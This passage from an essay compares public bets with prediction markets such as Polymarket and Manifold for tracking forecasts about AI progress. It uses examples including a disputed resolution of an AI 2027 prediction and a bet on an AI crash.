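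A market also makes it harder to hold people to their predictions. The closing price reflects everyone's trades, and many traders on Polymarket are anonymous. For judging a particular expert's predictions, a bet under that expert's name is more useful than an accurate price. Anonymity protects researchers who fear embarrassment, so it may bring in more bettors but produce a poorer record of who was right.

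The greatest loss may be that the two sides no longer draft the terms together. On Manifold, a trader asked how a market's creator would judge a prediction from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, that AI could do everything taught in a computer science degree. The creator answered that there would have to be an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer, which is very different from passing every course. Traders could only accept this change, complain or sell, whereas two bettors would have had to agree on it and might have discovered in the process what they really disagreed about.

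People can combine a public bet with a market. After Remmelt and Abramovitch published their bet on an AI crash, a reader opened a Manifold market based on it. The bettors had already argued over the terms and publicly taken opposite sides, and other people could then join for a small amount of play money. Traders could also sell their shares if they changed their minds, whereas Remmelt stuck to the bet after he lost confidence in it.
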